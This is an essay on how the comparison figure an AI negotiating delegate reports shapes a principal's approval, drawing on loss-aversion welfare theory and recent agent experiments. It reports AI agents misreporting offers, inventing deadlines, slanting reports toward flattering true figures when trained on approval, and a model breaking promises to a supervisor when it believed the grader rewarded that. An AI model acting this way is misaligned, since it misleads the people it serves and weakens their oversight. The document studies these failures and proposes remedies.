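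Suppose a manager buys computer support for a firm at $100 an hour. A total of x hours is worth 200x − 5x² dollars to the firm, so each additional hour is worth less than the one before. The firm does best with 10 hours, because any further hour is worth less than its $100 price. But the manager compares the purchase with an earlier contract, and each hour fewer than that contract provided feels like losing another $40.

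| Reference point | Hours bought | Value minus cost | Feeling of loss | Welfare if π = 0 | Welfare if π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 14 | $420 | −$80 | $420 | $340 |
| 14 hours | 14 | $420 | $0 | $420 | $420 |
| 12 hours | 12 | $480 | $0 | $480 | $480 |
| 10 hours | 10 | $500 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| 6 hours | 10 | $500 | $0 | $500 | $500 |

Lowering the reference point from 16 hours to 14 has only what Reck and Seibold call a direct effect. The manager buys 14 hours either way but no longer feels an $80 loss, which matters only if π is 1. Lowering it from 14 to 10 changes the purchase, because the manager no longer avoids a feeling of loss by buying hours that cost more than they are worth. The firm gains $80 whatever π is. If π is 0, this gain is a behavioural effect, meaning that welfare improves because the person makes a better choice.

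When the person isn't buying exactly r, the general formula is:

change in welfare as r rises = −(1 − π) × vₓ × xᵣ + π × vᵣ

The behavioural effect depends on the product of vₓ, the change in feeling from a little more of the good, and xᵣ, the change in the amount bought when r rises. The direct effect depends on vᵣ, the change in feeling when r rises but the purchase stays the same. The direct effect is zero if π is 0. The behavioural effect is zero if π is 1, because the person has already taken the feelings into account correctly, so a small change in the purchase makes almost no difference to welfare.

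When the person buys exactly r, raising r changes welfare at a rate of u′(r) − p, the value of a little more of the good minus its price, for either value of π. At 12 hours, another hour is worth about $80 and costs $100, so raising the reference point lowers welfare at a rate of about $20 an hour.

Neither welfare column in the table falls as the reference point drops. Reck and Seibold prove that under simple loss aversion, a lower reference point never reduces welfare, whether or not feelings of gain and loss count. People who disagree about π can therefore agree that lowering r does no harm, although they may disagree about how much good it does.

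### When a lower reference point does harm

The proof treats r as exogenous, or set outside the model, and assumes that outcomes are certain. It also assumes that an outcome equal to r causes no feeling of gain or loss, and that a small increase in the good matters more just below r than just above it. It leaves out diminishing sensitivity, the curve that reversed the choice between selling the van and waiting. Under these conditions, whether lowering r helps or harms depends on the form of v, not on π.

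People may have reference points for two goods, and lowering one reference point may raise the other. A delegate who says that similar vans sell for "$8,500, paid the same day" makes a $9,000 price look better but a month's delay in payment look worse. When two reference points are linked like this, the best reference point is usually what the person would choose without any feelings of gain or loss, and setting a lower one can reduce welfare.

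Another possibility is that people undervalue gains rather than giving extra weight to losses. Choices alone can't distinguish this from simple loss aversion, because people could make exactly the same choices in both cases. But if people undervalue gains, a higher reference point would improve welfare. Reck and Seibold think loss aversion is more likely, based on evidence from psychology and neuroscience.

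They applied the model to retirement in Germany, where the pension system's normal retirement age was 65 for workers born in 1946. These workers were roughly thirty times more likely to retire in the month they reached that age than the pattern at nearby ages would suggest. If people see working past the normal age as a loss of leisure, raising that age lowers their reference point for leisure.

Reck and Seibold simulated raising the normal retirement age to 66 and found a gain, including the benefit to the pension system, of €7,638 per worker if π is 0 and €8,749 if π is 1. In practice such a reform also cuts some pensions, and with those cuts included, the workers themselves lost an average of €2,379 if π is 0 and €1,268 if π is 1. The value of π mattered more for a financial bonus that delayed retirement by the same amount. The bonus produced a gain of €8,219 per worker if π is 0 but a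 loss of €523 if π is 1.

Adding a reference point for income reduced the gain from raising the normal age to €2,713 if π is 1. The best normal age was then slightly below 66, whereas it was above 68 if π is 0. The abstract of the 2026 published version reports benefits only from "local increases" in the normal age.

### Closed deals and pending deals

Reck and Seibold do not discuss delegates, so applying their model to a delegate's report means extending it. The main distinction is whether the principal can still change the deal.

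Once the van's sale is binding, the price can't change, so only the direct effect remains. Suppose the owner is dwelling on the $11,000 target and the delegate points out that the dealer would have paid $8,000. If π is 0, this doesn't change how well the sale has served the owner. If π is 1 and Λ is 1, it removes a disappointment equivalent to losing $2,000. An accurate reminder therefore doesn't reduce the owner's welfare from that sale and may increase it.

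A pending deal is different because a high reference point can be useful if it counteracts another bias. Simple loss aversion alone does not create this difference. In that model, an owner with a low reference point feels no loss and chooses the option that is worth most, but the model contains no other biases. An earlier abstract of the paper states that lowering reference points generally improves welfare "absent countervailing externalities or biases".

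Suppose a buyer has offered $9,000 but would pay $9,600 if the delegate kept negotiating. Waiting would cost the owner $200 in inconvenience, but the owner dislikes haggling and estimates the cost at $700. With Λ at 1, an owner who compares the price with $8,000 accepts the $9,000, because $9,600 minus $700 is only $8,900. An owner who compares it with $11,000 holds out, because the extra $600 also reduces the disappointment by $600.

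| Comparison before the deal closes | Comparison afterwards | Sale price | Money minus real inconvenience (π = 0) | After subtracting disappointment (π = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| $11,000 | $11,000 | $9,600 | $9,400 | $8,000 |
| $11,000 | $8,000 | $9,600 | $9,400 | $9,400 |

If the owner keeps the same reference point throughout, π determines whether $8,000 or $11,000 is better. But on either view, the owner does best by comparing the price with $11,000 until the deal closes and with $8,000 afterwards. This supports Leigh Thompson's advice to change reference points after bargaining. The example ignores any disappointment during the bargaining, and it works only if the owner doesn't anticipate the switch, because anticipating it would give the owner less reason to hold out.

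A low comparison can also make the principal forget a better option. Suppose the buyer offers $7,800 and the delegate mentions only that another dealer offered $7,500. An owner who compares the price with $7,500 sees a $300 gain and approves, even though the first dealer would still pay $8,000. Under simple loss aversion, counting the owner's feelings doesn't justify this approval, because selling to the first dealer would have brought in another $200 without any feeling of loss.

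### Why the result does not justify flattering reports

The proof that a lower r never reduces welfare takes r as given, whereas a delegate chooses which figure to report. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a flattering comparison is harmless or even kind, as a delegate might argue. The principal may notice the choice and ignore the figure, or begin to distrust the rest of the report. Reck and Seibold raise a similar problem with retirement. Workers might accept somewhat later normal ages, but they may not believe that 80 is a normal age to retire.

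If the reference point is what the owner expected to get, as Kőszegi and Rabin propose, lowering it means changing the owner's beliefs, which new evidence can justify but a misleading figure can't. The model also leaves out beliefs about the market that could turn out to be false, and such beliefs can affect later deals. An owner who wrongly concludes that similar vans usually sell for $8,000 may feel better about the $9,000 sale and then sell a second van too cheaply.

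Simple loss aversion at least limits how much a delegate can gain by lowering r, because lowering it further brings no benefit once the price no longer feels like a loss. If gains also feel good and π is 1, there is no such limit, and the best reference point is the lowest possible one. The delegate would then help the owner most by convincing them that the van was almost worthless. The owner would be delighted with $9,000, but might also have approved $1,000. Even if feelings have some weight, it is hard to accept that the owner is best off in that position.

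The model also leaves out that principals use their approval to reject bad terms and their ratings to decide whether to keep a delegate. If a delegate can raise a rating by choosing an easier comparison, the delegate has an incentive to do so, and the principal learns less from the rating about the delegate's work. This is true even after the deal has closed and the owner can no longer change it. A reminder of the dealer's offer is therefore safer if the delegate also gives the owner the market evidence needed to judge the price.

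### Whether the disappointment is as large as the choice suggests

Someone who thinks feelings should count still has to decide how much. When π is 1, the model gives a feeling the same weight in welfare as it had in the decision. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is.

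Experiments suggest that losses affect people less than they predict. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), gave 51 students $5 each and then tossed a coin to decide whether they would win another $5 or lose $3. The students predicted that losing $3 would affect their mood more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later. Those who won felt about as happy as they had expected, but those who lost felt better than they had expected at both times.

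Kermer and colleagues asked some students what they expected to think about. Those who went on to lose had mostly expected to be disappointed, but afterwards they more often thought about the $2 they still had. That consolation was easy to find because the sums were small and the experimenters had supplied the money. The researchers accept that larger losses may hurt more than gains of the same size please, but they expect people to overestimate the difference.

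*Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* (Merkle, 2019) found a similar gap at larger stakes, following investors at a British bank from 2008 to 2010. Their loss aversion coefficient was about 2.2 for returns they anticipated but only about 1.2 for returns they had experienced. If the van's owner had the same coefficients, the extra weight on a $2,000 shortfall would be $2,400 when the owner decides but only $400 afterwards. Counting feelings as the owner experiences them would then mean setting π closer to one-sixth than to 1.

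Reck and Seibold cite more recent research as evidence that the pain of losses is real and not just a prediction error. Yet a review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) reports that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to the loss aversion in their choices. Both claims can be true, because a loss can hurt even if it hurts no more than an equal gain pleases. The investors' lower coefficient therefore implies less extra weight on losses, but a disappointed owner can still feel the ordinary displeasure of getting less than they hoped for.

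People usually know whether an event will make them feel good or bad, but not how strongly, according to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022). They tend to overestimate the strength and duration of future feelings, which Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2005) calls the impact bias. They forget how much else will be on their minds and don't expect to come to terms with bad news as quickly as they do.

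The bias also appears in bargaining. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people who made reasonably high offers and unexpectedly failed to reach a deal felt less regret than they had predicted. But in a second study, about marks for coursework, students slightly underestimated their regret. An owner who turns down $9,000 for fear of regretting the deal may be overestimating that regret, but a delegate can't be sure of that.

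### When to ask how the principal feels

In *How We Feel about the Deal*, Movius and Wilson (2011) apply this research to negotiation. Negotiators imagine the moment of success or failure and leave out the ordinary days that follow. They also explain away disappointing results, for example by deciding that profit mattered less than the relationship. If principals do this on their own, a flattering report spares them less disappointment than the delegate might think. Its benefit may also be brief, while a false belief about the market can last much longer.

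Movius and Wilson therefore warn researchers not to rely only on satisfaction measured right after a deal. They suggest waiting and then asking people to consider the deal alongside similar ones. But when researchers wait, people misremember how they felt. Supporters of George W. Bush later overestimated how happy the result of the 2000 US presidential election had made them, and supporters of Al Gore overestimated how unhappy they had been. A delegate who wants to know how a deal has affected the principal would need to ask more than once.

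People can honestly report what they remember and still misjudge an experience as a whole. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which patients reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later ratings depended mainly on the pain at its worst and at the end, and had almost no relation to how long the procedure lasted (a correlation of 0.03). In another experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for 60 seconds and once for 90 seconds, with the water warming slightly at the end of the longer trial. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, although it involved more discomfort.

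People could only endure these short episodes, so the numbers may not apply to a negotiation. Kahneman and colleagues also limit their standard to cases where someone has already judged that pleasure and pain are what matter. In those cases, duration should count, which affects which feelings about a deal deserve attention. People often judge an outcome by the moment of change, such as giving up the van, instead of by life afterwards. A manager may be upset for an afternoon about a supplier's price but annoyed every week for two years by its late deliveries. By this standard, the deliveries should weigh more, even if the price dominates the manager's first rating.

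Someone who sets π at 0 still has a practical reason to ask about feelings. Movius and Wilson cite research by Jared Curhan and colleagues in which negotiators' feelings about a past negotiation predicted their willingness to deal with the same counterpart again much better than its objective results did. A manager who resents a good supply contract may refuse to renew it and end up with a worse one.

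## How the comparison an AI delegate reports changes endorsement

AI agents already negotiate for people, and in one experiment the people they represented showed little sign of noticing how well the agents had bargained. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let its model Claude trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend and haggled in the company's chat software, without needing anyone to approve its deals.

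Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and employees later exchanged goods according to its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. Employees answered the survey before learning which market was real or how the markets differed.

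| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.217 higher | 0.378 |
| People who ranked their Opus market above their Haiku market | 17 of 28 | 0.345 |
| Fairness of a deal, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 against 4.06 | – |

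The median item sold for $12, so a difference of about $2.50 was a large share of the price. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus handled the sale and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off, and the survey is consistent with that but too small to establish it. The satisfaction gap of 0.217, with a p-value of 0.378, implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.3 to +0.7, so people may have been noticeably more satisfied with the better agents. Among the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the preference to be statistically significant. The fairness scale ran from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other", with 4 in the middle. If the two ends stood for the seller and the buyer, ratings of a weak agent's bad sales and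 bad purchases would fall on opposite sides of 4 and cancel out in the average.

Project Deal provides even less evidence about reference points, because Anthropic didn't vary them. Employees saw the results of all four markets before rating their deals, so the seller of the bike could have compared $38 with $65, with the asking price they gave in the interview, or with the lowest price they would take. Nobody knows which comparison employees made, if any. Perhaps they couldn't tell a good price from an average one, like the truck buyers in Novemsky and Schweitzer's study, or perhaps they didn't care about $3.

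An earlier result gives a rough sense of how large the satisfaction gap is. The MBA students who received the same $450,000 offer for a condominium differed by 1.44 points on a seven-point scale, depending on whether they thought about their walk-away price or their target. The tasks differ too much for the two gaps to be compared strictly, but the comparison a delegate chooses to report may well affect the principal's rating more than the delegate's skill does.

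### Who gets the last word

People seem to want more control than Project Deal gave them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each game offered a different form of AI help. The Advisor recommended moves that the player could change, the Coach commented on a plan the player had already made, and the Delegate acted for the player, who couldn't veto its moves. Players could also ignore the AI on any turn.

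When asked which they would use again, 44 percent of participants chose the Advisor, 19 percent the Delegate and 15 percent the Coach, while 21 percent wanted no AI. But the Delegate was the only one that may have increased the groups' earnings. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI captured 0.537 of the largest possible gain. Access to the Delegate added 0.084 to that, access to the Coach 0.026 and access to the Advisor 0.006. The Delegate's p-value was 0.033, which rises to 0.10 after a correction for testing three forms of help, so the evidence that it increased earnings is only suggestive.

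Zhu and colleagues think players made the AI's proposals worse by editing or ignoring them. Of the players who asked the Advisor for a proposal, 29 percent changed it, more often to a smaller trade than a larger one. Players who had decided whether to accept an offer before hearing from the Coach kept their decision 96 percent of the time. Players had only 60 seconds per turn, and the AI took more than ten of those seconds, so some may have been in a hurry.

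If principals insist on approving deals themselves, developers will probably let them, which makes the report principals read before approving more important. The 96 percent figure also suggests that it may be hard to change the mind of a principal who has already judged a deal by showing them a comparison, although the Coach gave advice on a game and did not compare the deal with others.

### One true figure out of five

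A simple model shows how much power a delegate gains from choosing the comparison. The delegate brings back a price x and knows several true comparison figures. It reports one of them, r, which the principal adopts as the reference point. The principal endorses the deal if their rating of the price, v(x), is at least a threshold t.

For a seller, a higher r always means a lower rating. In the first section's van example, the owner approves most of the $9,000 sale when the delegate compares it with the dealer's $8,000 offer, the lowest of the five figures, and least when the delegate compares it with the $12,000 asking price, the highest. The delegate can make either comparison without saying anything false.

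The lowest price the owner would endorse is:

x = r + t, if t is at least 0

x = r + t/λ, if t is below 0

The table applies this with λ = 2 to a strict owner, who endorses only deals that don't feel like a loss (t = 0), and to a lenient owner, who tolerates some disappointment (t = −2,000).

| Figure reported | Lowest price the strict owner endorses | Lowest price the lenient owner endorses |
|---|---|---|
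| Dealer's offer, $8,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Neighbour's price, $9,500 | $9,500 | $8,500 |
| Price the owner paid, $10,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Target price, $11,000 | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| Asking price, $12,000 | $12,000 | $11,000 |

The strict owner endorses the $9,000 sale only after hearing about the dealer. The lenient owner endorses it after hearing about the dealer, the neighbour's price or the price originally paid, but not after hearing the target or the asking price. The strict owner treats the reported figure as the lowest acceptable price, so a delegate who chooses which figure to report also chooses the walk-away price the owner acts on.

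The model fails for the $7,000 in the first row. An owner who has just heard that a dealer will pay $8,000 would hardly accept $7,000 from someone else, however lenient their threshold. The model treats the dealer's offer only as a comparison, but the owner could also accept it.

The model also assumes that the owner ignores every figure except the delegate's. Suppose instead that the owner has been thinking about the $11,000 target and gives the delegate's $8,000 figure a weight of w, so that the reference point is 8,000w + 11,000(1 − w). The strict owner then endorses the $9,000 sale only if w is at least two-thirds. At w = ½, the reference point is $9,500 and the sale rates −1,000, which satisfies the lenient owner but not the strict one. A delegate can therefore have less influence over a principal with firm expectations than over one who has never thought about the price.

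A suspicious owner can also defend against this by treating the delegate's silence as evidence. If the owner knows that the delegate wants approval, and the delegate mentions only the dealer, the other figures are probably less flattering. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers who assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out can force the seller to reveal everything. But this defence works only if the owner knows the delegate's motive and which figures the delegate could have reported. An owner who has never heard about the neighbour's sale won't notice that it is missing.

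### Why a delegate might choose each figure

A delegate can often raise an owner's rating more easily by reporting a different comparison figure than by getting a better price. If the delegate compares the $9,000 sale with the dealer's offer instead of the $11,000 target, the owner's rating rises to +1,000. If the owner kept comparing the price with the target, the delegate would have to sell the van for $12,000, or $3,000 more, to get the same rating.

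A delegate who earns a fee when the van sells has a reason to report the dealer's offer, and so does an AI delegate whose developer trains it on approvals. An honest delegate would also be right to report the offer if the owner is deciding whether to sell.

A delegate who wants the owner to refuse an offer can compare it with the target or the asking price. A lawyer who charges by the hour gains from longer talks, and so might a company that charges for each hour an AI agent runs. An honest delegate who knows the buyer can pay more might also mention the target to keep the owner from settling too early.

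A delegate has reason to quote the neighbour's $9,500 only when the van sells for more than that. This matters most for a principal who reads many reports. A firm's purchasing agent could compare one contract with last year's price, the next with a rival's quote and another with the supplier's opening demand, choosing whichever makes the contract look good. Every report would truthfully describe a gain. If they all used the same comparison, the manager could see which contracts were worse.

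Even before there is a deal, the delegate can influence how the owner will rate it, for example by reporting weak demand so that the owner expects less. As with the order of interim reports, the owner may not think of such a remark as part of the final report.

### When the figure comes from the other side

A buyer's opening offer adds to the true figures a delegate can compare the price with. Suppose one buyer opens at $8,800 and settles at $9,000, and another opens at $6,000 and settles at $8,500. If the delegate reports how far each buyer moved, the first sale appears as a gain of $200 and the second as a gain of $2,500. The owner would rate the second sale higher, although it brings in $500 less.

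This works even if the second buyer has no agreement with the delegate. A delegate who looks for the most flattering true figure will find the $6,000 opening offer and report it, which also makes the delegate look like a tough negotiator. The mayor who judged a settlement by the ministry's opening offer relied on the same kind of figure.

A buyer can also send a question through the delegate, such as "Does this beat your other offer?" If the delegate relays it faithfully, the owner gets the same prompt that led condominium sellers to ask for less, when the buyer might still pay more. The effect might be weaker because the owner doesn't face the buyer, or the owner might trust the question more because it comes from their own side.

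A delegate could prevent this by reporting only the buyer's terms, but the wording of an offer can contain useful information. A buyer who keeps asking about the dealer may be worried about losing the van, and an owner who sees only "$9,000, payment today" can't know that. The delegate could instead pass on the buyer's comparisons and label them as the buyer's. The owner would then know where the number came from, but might still be influenced by it.

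### No direct test yet

No published experiment appears to have varied the comparison in an AI delegate's report while keeping the deal's terms the same. The closest work studies related behaviour in AI agents or related influence on people.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents. In some, one agent represented a user simulated by another AI model, who answered questions and had to consent to the final deal. The user couldn't see the messages between the agents and relied on their own agent's reports. Agents with a user got payouts 13.7 percent higher on average, apparently because the user gave them useful information. The gain disappeared when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

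An AI judge found misconduct towards the user in 14.3 percent of the games with a user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. Such behaviour persisted with the passive user and did not correlate with payouts, so Pan and colleagues regard it as a failure rather than an effective tactic.

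Their definition of misreporting includes leaving out an important alternative. A delegate who got approval for a $7,800 sale by hiding the dealer's $8,000 offer would count as misreporting. One who mentioned the dealer but not the neighbour's higher price probably wouldn't, because the neighbour's sale isn't something the owner can choose. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for personal AI agents, has a narrower measure. It records when an agent asks the principal to approve an amount the other side hasn't offered, so it wouldn't flag a comparison that is flattering but true. It treats such requests as a sign of poor candour but not as a breach of loyalty.

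Simulated users also can't show how a person would react. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) offers some evidence on this from a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The agent was instructed to favour a randomly chosen option, and the analysts went with that option 86 percent of the time. Because the choice was random, the agent wasn't just recommending what the analysts would have chosen anyway. However, choosing a statistical method is very different from judging a sale, and an agent that argues for an option does more than report a number beside it.

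Project Deal's design could be used to test directly whether the reported comparison changes endorsement. Many items sold at different prices across the four markets, so a seller's report could truthfully mention either the highest or the lowest price from the other three. Anthropic could have shown each seller one of these prices at random, along with the terms of their own deal, and asked them to rate the deal and say whether they endorsed it. It could then have shown everyone all the prices and asked again, to separate the effect of learning about prices from the effect of framing.

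### Training a delegate on approval

If a developer trains a delegate on principals' approval, the delegate can learn to choose flattering figures even if nobody intends it. Suppose the delegate earns one point for each endorsement, and the endorsement rates are again 80 percent after a flattering comparison and 50 percent after a harsh one. If the delegate uses the flattering comparison with probability p, the expected reward is:

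0.8p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.3p

The reward rises with p whatever the price, so training pushes p towards 1. Penalising false statements doesn't prevent this, because both comparisons are true. Approval also gives the delegate little incentive to bargain, because a delegate who can always mention the dealer's $8,000 earns the same one point from the strict owner at $8,001 as at $9,000.

Audits could offset the incentive, but they would have to be frequent or carry a large penalty. If a developer checked one report in 20 for selective comparisons, the penalty would have to exceed six points to outweigh a 0.3-point gain (0.3 ÷ 0.05 = 6). The developer would also need a rule for which omissions count as selective.

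Theorists had described the general problem, that an AI system can influence the preferences it serves, before AI delegates were common. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that training methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for changing what people want. They compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and found that each either permitted some unwanted influence or made the system too cautious. A comparison figure in a delegate's report is a small example of the problem, because the report helps to form the owner's judgment of the sale, which the delegate is supposed to satisfy.

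The delegate in the formula only has to repeat what earned a reward, and needn't know anything about its training. More recent work concerns models that do take their training into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

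To measure this, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while the developer's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models came from early and late stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

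| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on harmless matters of coding style. None of these experiments involved reports to a principal, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. But the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. If a delegate of this kind came to believe that its grader rewarded endorsements, instructing it to give principals balanced reports might not be enough.

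A single report can't show whether a delegate chose its comparison to win approval. When the van sells for $9,000, the dealer's $8,000 offer is both the right comparison for the owner's decision and the most flattering of the five figures, so an honest delegate and one seeking approval could write the same sentence. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about their models, whose motives become visible only when the grader and the developer want different things.

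A delegate faces such a case when a buyer offers $7,800, one dealer would pay $8,000, and another would pay only $7,500. An honest delegate reports the $8,000, and the owner refuses the buyer's offer, but a delegate seeking approval reports only the $7,500. Researchers could adapt the two-copy method to this case by teaching one copy that graders reward endorsements and the other that they reward complete reports, then counting how often each leaves out the better dealer.

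### What developers might learn from lawyers

Lawyers have long negotiated for clients who must approve the result, and Anthropic has reportedly asked them for advice. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, wrote in October 2026 that the company was consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, traces the story to one newspaper, the *Financial Times*, which attributed it to two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The story describes what Anthropic wants to learn, not rules its agents follow.

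Lawyers' rules also cover how to describe a finished deal to the client, which is a separate matter from the reported questions about loyalty to the client and respect for the other party. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions, and to let the client decide whether to settle. A lawyer who got a settlement approved by hiding a better alternative would violate that standard. The rules are less specific about a lawyer who mentions every alternative but dwells on the comparison that makes the settlement look best.

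### Fixing the yardstick before the talks

The simplest remedy is for the principal to choose the comparison before the delegate starts bargaining. If the delegate must compare the sale with $9,500, it can improve its rating only by getting a higher price. A high comparison price also gives a delegate trained on ratings a stronger incentive to bargain, just as a high target gives an owner more reason to keep haggling.

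Someone still has to choose which comparison the delegate reports, and researchers who evaluate agents already use several. In one analysis, Anthropic measured what share of the range between a seller's minimum and asking prices an agent captured. The $9,000 van sale scores 25 percent on this measure, since the range runs from $8,000 to $12,000. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* divides the gain over the principal's walk-away price by the gain a faithful agent could have achieved. If a faithful agent could have sold the van for $9,800, the most the buyer would pay, the sale scores 56 percent. The second measure is a better indicator of the delegate's skill, but the buyer's limit is usually unknown outside a simulation.

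When results are measured against the seller's own asking price, a seller who sets a high price to motivate the delegate will tend to see lower scores. In Project Deal, sellers who told Claude to bargain aggressively also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Their items sold for only roughly $6 more, almost all of which reflected the higher asking prices, and their agents did not capture a significantly larger share of the range.

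The delegate shouldn't choose the comparison for the principal either, even with good intentions. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, then ranked ten books. Their agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is impressive for such a short conversation, but an agent with such a rough idea of a person's tastes could easily pick a comparison the person doesn't care about.

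The main drawback of fixing a reference point is that it can go out of date. If prices for used vans drop by a tenth during the talks, an owner who keeps comparing offers with $9,500 may turn down a good one. The owner could let the delegate change the reference point if its report gives the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change. The delegate could still argue for one that is easier to beat, but the owner would be able to see the attempt.

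### Reporting several figures

A delegate could instead report every relevant figure. The owner would then know the neighbour's price, the target and the dealer's offer, and a buyer's low opening offer would be only one figure among several.

More figures don't always lead to a better decision, though. If the owner gives all five van comparisons equal weight, the average rating with λ at 2 is −2,400, so the strict owner refuses the sale and ends up with the dealer's $8,000. People may not average their comparisons. If a bad comparison can cancel a good one, as in the coin experiment, one unfavorable figure might make the owner think badly of a sale that is better than the alternative.

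A delegate can also slant a long list by adding to it. If the delegate adds a second dealer's $7,500 and a buyer's opening offer of $7,500, the average rises from −2,400 to about −1,286. The lenient owner, whose threshold is −2,000, then switches from refusing to endorsing, even though neither the sale nor the owner's real alternatives have improved.

The delegate's report would be more helpful if it labeled each figure with the decision it bears on. The dealer's offer bears on whether to take the deal, and recent sales of similar vans bear on whether to push for more or hire the delegate again. The report should also give the number of sales and how the delegate selected them. It can leave out the price the owner paid years ago, which helps with none of these decisions. If a deal involves a risk, the delegate can help in a similar way by describing each option as both a gain and a loss.

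Zhu and colleagues suggest showing users counterfactual outcomes, or what would have happened otherwise, to help them judge how far to rely on an AI. A designer has to decide whether to show the principal's alternative to the deal, the likely result of further bargaining or the result a human would have got. Zhu and colleagues also suggest a veto window, in which the AI's action goes ahead unless the user objects in time. This makes it even easier to win endorsement with a flattering comparison, because the principal endorses the deal by doing nothing. However, they warn that users who feel they must check everything lose much of the benefit of delegating.

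### Randomising the figure

A company with many users could measure the effect of comparisons by having its software show a random half of the principals one true figure and the other half a different one. Goldin and Reck's method could then estimate what share of the principals whose answer doesn't depend on the figure endorse the deal.

The number of principals needed depends on the size of the effect. A company would need about 40 principals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 50 percent at the usual significance level, and nearly 1,500 in each to have the same chance of detecting a drop from 65 to 60 percent.

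The experiment will cause some principals to refuse good deals. Suppose each refusal costs an owner $1,000, the difference between the van's sale price and the dealer's offer. The larger effect produces about 12 extra refusals among 40 owners, for a total loss of $12,000, while the smaller one produces about 75 among 1,500, for a total loss of $75,000. Detecting a weaker effect therefore costs owners more in total, even though each owner is less likely to refuse a good deal because of it.

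The company could reduce these losses by recording each owner's first answer, then showing all the figures and acting only on the second answer. The first figure might still anchor the second answer, but the owner could reconsider. Running the experiment after the deal is binding would eliminate the losses, but it would then measure only ratings, because the owner would have nothing left to approve.

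Random assignment could also help with training. If the software chooses between the flattering and the harsh comparison with equal probability, endorsement in the earlier example averages 65 percent regardless of which comparison the delegate would have preferred. The delegate would then have to negotiate better terms to raise endorsement, although it might still slant the wording around the figure or influence which figures go on the list. Half of the principals would also receive the harsh comparison, so developers might prefer to use random figures with paid testers and a fixed, fuller report with real customers.
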